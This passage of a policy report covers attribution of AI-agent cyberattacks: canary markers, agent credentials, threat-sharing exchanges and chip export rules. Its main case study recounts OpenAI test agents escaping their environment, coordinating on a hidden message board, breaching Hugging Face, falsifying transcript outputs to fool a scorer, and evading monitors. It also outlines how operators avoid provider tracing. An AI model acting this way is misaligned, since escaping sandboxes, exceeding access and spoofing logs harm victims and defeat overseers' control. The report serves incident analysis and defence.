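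Operators can easily replace an account, and some whom Anthropic banned have returned. But changing accounts doesn't defeat a canary the way changing servers defeats a list of blocked addresses. If the new account's agent reads a marked file, the provider can find that account too. To avoid the search, the operator has to filter the text or stop using providers that cooperate.

An operator who runs the model privately avoids this kind of tracing, because no provider has a log. If he rents the chips, checks on cloud customers may still identify him. He can also use a private model to read the victim's files and ask a hosted model only general questions about what the private model finds, so a code in a file name would stay on his own machine. The operator of BOSSAI already combined commercial and private models.

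Logs also expire, and Chocron and colleagues don't say how long providers should keep them. An alarm on the marked file lets the authority ask the provider within minutes. A company that finds the intrusion months later can search its own records for a string that only the agent is likely to have read, but the provider may have deleted the matching logs or, for some enterprise customers, never kept them.

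The protocol assumes that providers search honestly and do not warn the customer. Chocron and colleagues think providers have reputational and legal reasons to do so. That is plausible when the request comes from police in the provider's own country, but less so when it comes from abroad. Unit 42's account of the Zhuhai case, for example, mentions no contact with DeepSeek. It is also hard to distinguish a provider that refuses from one that searched and found nothing.

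Even willing providers have reason to be cautious about privacy, because each search covers the sessions of every customer active at the time, nearly all of them innocent. The provider runs the search itself, so the authority learns about an account only if there is a match. But a government could also use the method against people who have attacked nobody, by putting a code on a dissident website and asking which customers' agents had read it. Registration and audits would leave a record of such a request, but it would be up to the provider to refuse it.

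### Credentials that agents carry

Honest operators could make much of this searching unnecessary by having their agents identify themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that any outside agent dealing with critical infrastructure carry an agent identifier, a signed digital credential with a lasting number for that agent. The credential would also state who operates the agent, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. A registry would record which credentials are valid.

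In their example, a hospital's agent files insurance claims. Its credential lists the hospital, the employee who authorised it and its permission to submit claims. When the agent also starts requesting a patient's old records, the insurer sees that this exceeds the listed permissions, blocks it and calls the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. Attribution is easy here because the hospital had no reason to hide that it ran the agent.

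A valid credential's signature and the registry can show who issued the credential, who is supposed to operate the agent and whether anyone has cancelled the credential. They can't show that the agent runs the software it claims to run, since it calls new tools and starts new sub-agents as it works. Some existing systems, including Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identify only the organisation behind the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers that distinguish each running copy, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents took an action.

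The man attacking the freight company would not use a credential that named him. He could use none, register under a false name and change it often, or steal one. A stolen credential would lead the freight company's staff to call an innocent hospital. Agents in rogue deployments might also drop their credentials. For example, the agent that invented several people during AISI's exercise might not have shown a credential that led back to AISI.

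A missing credential can help identify malicious agents if most honest agents have one. Suppose 1,000 agents contact an insurer in a day and 50 of them are malicious, all without credentials. If 40% of the honest agents carry one, 8% of the agents without credentials are malicious, compared with 5% of all agents. If 95% carry one, the share is about half, and the insurer can reasonably slow down the agents without credentials and log everything they do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some benefit even if only a plurality of agents have identifiers, but a missing identifier is useful for finding attackers only if nearly all honest agents have one.

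The insurer also has to know that a visitor is an agent. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look like a person, and since people would not carry agent credentials, the lack of them would not show that the visitor is an agent.

Microsoft, Cloudflare and Okta already offer ways to identify agents, but these are not fully compatible and compete with several other standards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidise identifiers in critical infrastructure, starting with health care and finance, where regulators already have rules to build on. Companies may object that the identifiers reveal how they organise their business, and keeping detailed identity records may conflict with European privacy law.

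### Sharing what each company sees

Canaries and credentials don't help much if the evidence stays with one company. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise providers' current public reports as slow, selective and hard to compare. Their proposed alert standard would require a provider to name the exact model version, the orchestration software and the method the attacker used to get past safeguards. It would also define terms such as the degree of automation, so that readers could check a figure like Anthropic's 80 to 90%.

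The proposal gives low priority to network addresses, domains and file hashes because Bianco's pyramid ranks them as easier to change than techniques and tools, which get high priority. This is reasonable for detecting attacks but doubtful for attribution. A model can copy a group's published techniques from a few pages of instructions, while an old domain connected the Olympic Destroyer hackers to earlier intrusions. Alerts would be more useful to investigators if they marked domains and similar records as important even when they are no longer useful for blocking.

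Public alerts cannot include customers' conversations or account records. For more sensitive evidence, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers and cloud companies would pool what they see to find campaigns that no member could recognise alone. In the Mexican intrusions, such a body might have connected the break-ins in Anthropic's logs with the data analysis in OpenAI's. It could also pass a canary request to all its members at once.

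The proposed exchange is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share evidence about scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it shares is new to the recipient. Another precedent is a US programme in which electric utilities automatically send network data to a central body. It covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. But scam links and network data are less private than conversations with an AI model, so neither precedent shows that AI providers would share conversations. Members would also worry about privacy and competition law, leaks and the loss of commercial secrets. The exchange would not cover an operator running a private model on his own chips.

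The alert standard and the exchange both still appear to be proposals. In July 2026, two months after the institute's report, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for a similar body, an "AI threat fusion center". The nearest official step came the same day. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the US government is bringing AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about vulnerabilities. That information helps companies repair their software, but it doesn't help anyone find the account behind an agent.

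At a meeting on 12 November, a US task force was still considering how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters account relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that supports much of the country's sharing of cyber threat information was then close to expiring. The White House's AI task force did not include CISA, the federal agency responsible for helping such companies with cybersecurity. Experts told Geller, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that CISA's absence could hamper work with those companies.

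## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face saw the attack but could not tell who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' own records but did not know that they had attacked another company. The two companies did not realize they were investigating the same intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

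No person ordered the attack, so it was a rogue deployment. OpenAI was the operator, and it also made the models and set up the software that ran them. OpenAI could have observed every layer of the operation except what the agents did on other companies' systems.

### Two timelines

The dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

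| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network; staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find a break-in on a shared server and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
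| 11 July | | Agents enter the production systems |
| 13 July | | Staff cut the agents off |
| 16 July | | Discloses the breach, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity; staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Asks Hugging Face to revoke credentials that the agents had collected | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
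| 21 July | Discloses that its models were responsible | |

### The signals inside OpenAI

The first signal came from Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that agents without internet access could install what they needed. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also forbidden internet access.

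The agents used the board to ask for help and pass on results, so it was a trace in the orchestration layer. The internet access was a trace in the infrastructure layer. Neither trace led to action, and in July the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know the board existed. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the information.

Also on 26 May, agents used leaked tokens (strings that give software access to a user's account) to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July breach. Hugging Face could in principle have noticed, but a few new files under real users' accounts would be hard to spot on a site that hosts so many.

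On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services are running. The sweep probed OpenAI's own machines, so it was behaviour on the target. Responders correctly traced it to a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to write working exploits for known software flaws. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

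OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and break into things, so knowing that the sweep came from such a test probably made it look harmless, whereas the same sweep from an accountant's laptop would have been much harder to excuse.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down late on 4 July, which set off an alert the next day. Responders found an unauthorised user account and some added software that could run commands, so these traces were in the accounts and infrastructure layers. This time they took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker, JFrog.

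But they treated the problem as a compromised server. The tests resumed on 7 July with the same models and tasks, and early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board made of folder names. Rebuilding the server had erased their old messages and set them back by about a day's work. The responders of 27 June had described the first board a week before the outage, but the leaders handling the outage had not heard of it.

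The alert on 19 July came from the accounts layer. At 12:03 UTC, the security tool detected unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

This signal may have led to action because it was harder to explain away. An agent asked to exploit one program has no reason to touch the company's identity system. Staff may also have been more alert because Hugging Face had disclosed its breach three days earlier, although they saw no connection at first.

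OpenAI's best evidence was in the model layer, but its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. But OpenAI had tuned the monitors used in its review to the behaviour in this incident, so they might do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

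A developer that cannot monitor everything could start with agents that have been stuck on one task for a long time. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

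### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from behaviour on its own machines. It used a language model to sort security alerts, and several related alerts revealed the break-in. The agents entered the production systems on a Saturday, and staff cut them off on Monday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

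Monitoring succeeded in this case. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and recognised that agents were carrying it out. By 16 July, it had made much less progress on attribution. The company thought the attacker's software was built on a harness for security research, but did not know whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. It could not name an account or organisation. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

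The agents worked from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They stored files in someone else's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they sent orders to the machines they had taken over through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. An investigator who traced any of these to its registered owner would have found another victim whose system or account the agents had hijacked.

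Identifying the model from its writing would probably have failed too. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so no defender could have had a sample of its writing, and the classifier that Pasquini and colleagues built would have attributed their text to some other model.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked sandbox, which recorded commands the agents had run there. Investigators matched the logs to records from Hugging Face's own servers, so they had both the command and its effect for many actions. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

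Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other defenders to plan for this problem before an incident. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs away from outside companies.

The resulting record covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, and 4,914, or 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered the production systems. Hugging Face's servers could have recorded few of those early actions, so most of the record of them came from the sandbox logs.

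Few victims could count on having such logs. The agents could have deleted them, or the sandbox's owner could have shut it down before anyone copied them. Even with the logs, the two companies' accounts differ in places. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates the first recovered root-level command in the outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access there to 11:34. The companies may be describing slightly different events, but anyone matching the two records by time alone could be off by hours.

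HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents had placed in public repositories for later collection. The repositories let the agents pass on data without their own server, but also left investigators with another copy of the evidence.

### What joined the two investigations

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. The responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. It had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier only to ask whether it was one of the victims.

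Shared credentials do not prove that two incidents are the same. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too, and OpenAI took the match only as a sign that the incidents might be connected. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Another attacker would have had no obvious reason to use the same stolen storage account and leave traces of OpenAI's internal server.

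The evidence that linked the cases therefore came from the accounts and infrastructure layers, and all of it would have been fairly easy to change. The agents could have stored the stolen credentials elsewhere or kept the hostname out of their files, but unlike an operator who wanted to stay hidden, they had no reason to keep the two investigations apart.

Hugging Face might eventually have reached OpenAI without the call, because it had the hostname. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether it made the owner obvious. Modal might also have helped, because its records might show where the connections to the sandbox came from. A marked file like the one Chocron and colleagues propose would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

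### How the public account changed

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a pre-release model working alongside GPT-5.6 Sol and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. A week later, the company added that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this short update with Hugging Face's long timeline. The missed signals from May, June and early July became public in August.

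The estimated extent of the breach also grew. On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which were apparently connected with the hacking tests.

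The reported number of agents changed most. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

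Hugging Face's timeline referred to "the agent". A victim can count commands but can't tell how many agents sent them. In this case, hundreds of agents shared the same sandbox, credentials and command channel, so from outside they could look like a single, very active intruder.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected Hugging Face's account of the motive. According to the transcripts, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Many had already worked out the secret codes that prove a task is solved, but believed the software would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Hugging Face had reasonably inferred from the datasets the agents opened that they wanted to steal the test's solutions.

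The assessment had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The missed warnings and the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the researchers say they know of no important removal they did not mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to read around 1,300 very long transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

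Still, they were able to check how much they had missed by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Their finding that hundreds of agents took part is therefore much better supported than their account of any one agent's reasoning.

### Records that the agents could alter

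A developer's own logs are usually the fullest record of what an agent did, but these agents tried to falsify them. They developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. In one, the command shown should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the method, and the steps an agent took to set it up remained visible.

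OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, or OpenAI may mean that the original logs still accurately recorded what the tool returned. Either way, some of the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues contained false outputs. An investigator with only the transcript, and no separate record from the machine where the command ran, could be wrong about what an agent had done.

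The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, even though it plainly described the deception. This made the reasoning an unusually good source in this case, but it may be less useful in future cases. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

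### What OpenAI changed

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym. It also removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. On 23 July staff reported that every job using the research model's family had stopped, but six days later they found another version still running. OpenAI could not reliably stop its own models because it had no complete list of where they were.

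OpenAI made lasting changes in three areas. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, and two separate sets of network controls enforce this. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. Responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

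This last rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule might not have changed the outcome that day, because the responders had an explanation that satisfied them. The rule's effect depends largely on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI is drawing up a list that includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

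Despite the new controls, another research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed and that the company paused training of its most capable models.

In October OpenAI moved frontier training into environments without an internet connection and had its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for a developer to find such routes in testing than to learn of them from a victim, but the results suggest that others probably remain.

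OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In July, agents reached the internet about three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's production servers. An automatic stop would have prevented the breach if monitoring had detected a connection made through a permitted service.

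A central system now tracks every research job in which a model is producing output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and severe alerts allow another 30 minutes for a decision, so a stop could come about an hour after detection. In July, the agents took under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters, so an hour would have been soon enough if an alert had come at the start.

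### When no person is hiding

In several of the earlier cases, investigators could not trace an account to the organisation behind it. Here, one exchange between two companies established the link, and a public admission followed the next day. OpenAI preserved its records, gave transcripts to outside researchers and helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack. Someone who had ordered the attack would have had strong reason to delete the transcripts and not respond.

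OpenAI chose to be that open. Hugging Face could not inspect OpenAI's systems, and outside researchers saw what OpenAI invited them to see. Another company in the same position might keep quiet to avoid lawsuits or a delay to its next product. It might also not know that its agents had done anything wrong, just as OpenAI did not know when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July.

The victim's technical work was no easier than in a deliberate attack, because the agents encrypted their data, used stolen credentials and gave a malicious code change an innocent description. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, agents altered their transcripts to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of wanting to fool people. As in AISI's exercise, the agents concealed what they were doing even though no person had a reason to conceal it.

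The question of blame remained open even after the organisation was known. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he believed there was no malicious intent. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. The evidence of what the agents did is unusually complete. A court would probably care more about what OpenAI's staff knew on 26 May and 27 June, but the published reports give the least detail about that.

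### Agents outside their owner's systems

The agents' models ran on OpenAI's infrastructure throughout, even though their commands reached several other companies, so this was a rogue deployment inside the owner's systems. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning and, once it knew about the operation, could end it by stopping the tests.

Programs and keys that agents leave behind can remain after the agents are stopped. The agents had put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new orders every five seconds. Without a model to send orders, it would have kept checking and done nothing else. The signing keys they left in Artifactory were more dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found them, along with forgery code from the earlier attack, and used both to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, so responders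 also have to find and remove anything another agent could use.

A rogue deployment outside the owner's systems would be harder to deal with. An agent might copy its model to machines elsewhere, if it could get enough suitable chips. The owner's logs would then end at the escape, the owner could no longer halt the agent, and investigators would have no more evidence than when a person runs an open-weight model privately. An agent might instead use a stolen key to access a model through a provider, which would still have a log and could cut off the key.

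Identifying the model could be more useful here than in most intrusions, because thousands of operators may use a popular model but only one company should have an unreleased one. If that company recognised its model in the traces, investigators would know where the agent came from. They still might not find anyone who was running it, since the nearest thing to an operator could be a company that had lost control of the agent weeks earlier. The names on the accounts could also be invented or stolen.

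As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which agents obtained their own computing power and kept running without their owner. The Hugging Face incident was not one, because the agents depended on OpenAI's machines until the end. By the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which an agent built by one of the big AI companies defied its user's wishes, escaped from a test or made up its results.

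The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of absence for agents outside a company than for agents inside one, because nobody keeps a complete log of what happens outside. Victims might report such an agent as an ordinary intruder, as Hugging Face did at first with OpenAI's agents. But the agent would still need chips to run on, and their owner might notice.

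## Customer checks and licences for computing power

An agent that escaped its owner would need chips to run on, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model so that no provider can read their requests. If the chips are rented, the company that owns them knows who is paying for them and how they are being used, even without reading the customer's data. The US government has begun to regulate who may rent large numbers of AI chips, mainly to slow Chinese companies' training of advanced models. The rules are therefore poorly suited to finding an attacker who needs only a few chips.

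### What a cloud host can see

Suppose the man attacking the freight company stops buying access to a model and instead rents ten chips from a cloud host to run an open-weight model himself. Besides the usual account and payment details, the host knows how many chips he has, when they are running, and which network addresses they exchange data with.

None of this looks suspicious by itself. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, ten chips cost $8,640 for 12 days, the length of one of the campaigns that Unit 42 tracked. Many small software companies have larger bills. The connections the host sees depend on where he keeps the harness. If it is on the same machines as the model, the host sees connections to the first hijacked router, but if it is on a server elsewhere, the host sees only an encrypted connection to that server.

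The host's records become much more useful once investigators have a lead. If police find the server with the harness, its settings will contain the address of the rented chips, and the host can look up who was renting them.

Timing might also help. Chips draw more power while they are answering requests, and the freight company's log shows when the agent was acting. A customer whose chips were busy during every burst of commands and idle during every gap would be a strong suspect. Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements suggest that a host could collect the necessary data, but nobody appears to have tried matching it to a victim's log. The pattern would be much less clear if the same chips were also serving other agents.

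### How many chips a model needs

Training a large model takes many chips, linked by fast connections and working together for weeks. A finished model needs far fewer, because the main requirement is enough memory to hold its parameters:

$$\text{chips} \geq \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{memory per chip}}$$

At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 GB and fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB, so it needs at least 13 of these chips for the parameters alone, plus some memory for the text it is processing.

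GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July, falls between these sizes. The first model in the series, Z.ai's GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, it needs ten 80 GB chips, or six of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 GB each. Ten chips is within the range of eight to sixteen GPUs that the cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues estimated. An operator can also reduce the ten chips to five by compressing the parameters to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality.

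DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. The finished model has 671 billion parameters and fits on nine 80 GB chips. A cloud host would have few customers renting 2,048 linked chips for two months, but could have thousands renting nine.

### The US rule of November 2026

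US export controls on AI chips used to depend mainly on where the chips went. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies.

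A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that two things are true:

- The chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies.
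- Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape a requirement that depends on knowledge by deliberately avoiding the facts.

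The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB of memory, can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

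A Norwegian data centre that buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Singapore firm with a parent company in Shanghai is below the limit. If the firm later wants 1,000, the data centre needs a licence for the change, even though the chips arrived legally and never moved. Splitting the chips between two buildings would not avoid the licence requirement if the buildings were networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster expect the method of counting chips across linked data centres to be a major subject of industry comments.

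Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt from this export requirement if they file monthly reports, and that the rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

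### What a licence would reveal about an attack

The table compares the hardware sums with the rule's limit, assuming that every chip has the TPP of an H100.

| Use | Chips | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 30 billion parameters | 1 | 0.1% |
| Running DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 1.2% |
| Running a model the size of GLM-5 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Running a model with a trillion parameters | 13 | 1.7% |
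| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 270% |

The limit is reasonable for its purpose, since a Chinese company would far exceed it by training another DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips. An attack would normally need far less computing power, and even a very large operation could stay below the limit, which allows 75 copies of a model the size of GLM-5. If each copy served 16 agents at once, which is plausible, they could run 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages on OpenAI's message board in July.

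BIS would learn from a licence application where a data centre is, how much computing power it provides and which Chinese companies use it. The due diligence might also identify the owner behind a shell company, which investigators often can't do. But the published descriptions of the rule include no requirement for a data centre to record which model a customer runs, what the customer asks it or which networks the customer's machines contact. BIS would have a list of large customers, but an investigator would need other evidence to connect one of them to an attack.

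The rule would have added little in the cases already described. The operator of GTG-1002 used Claude and had no need to rent AI chips. The operator of BOSSAI ran the attacking models locally. In the Zhuhai case, the requests went to DeepSeek's own service. If DeepSeek had been running that service on rented chips abroad, a licence might have identified DeepSeek as the tenant, but Unit 42 already knew about DeepSeek from the operator's files. Unit 42 lacked DeepSeek's record of its customer.

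The rule could indirectly affect where such records are kept. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. This would make sense because a company can divide the work of answering requests among separate small sites, whereas training needs many linked chips. More Chinese models would then run in countries whose police could ask the data centre's operator for help. The operator would still see only the Chinese company as its customer, because that company would hold the users' accounts.

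### Earlier plans for customer checks

An older US proposal would have been more useful for finding attackers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's draft rule, published three years later, would have required companies to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the network addresses used to reach the account. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking.

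The identity check had no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreigner renting ten chips, or the single small server in the freight case. It would not have covered American customers, and a person with good forged documents might have passed it. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. The reporting requirement for AI training came from a separate order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

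That same month, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the parameters of some models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud company that risked helping a customer break the law was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model it was training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

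Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for selling certain chips to China, when BIS began to consider such sales case by case instead of expecting to refuse them. The Federal Register text (2026) requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must also describe those checks to BIS and list any intended remote users in certain countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that the checks are aimed especially at parties on US prohibited lists or tied to foreign militaries. The checks could in principle keep a military hacking unit off the chips, but the Chinese company that buys the chips does the checking and would have little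 reason to report a unit of its own country's army.

In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even outside China. It added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop existing use. The November rule is stricter. Morrison Foerster say some of its claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements are contestable.

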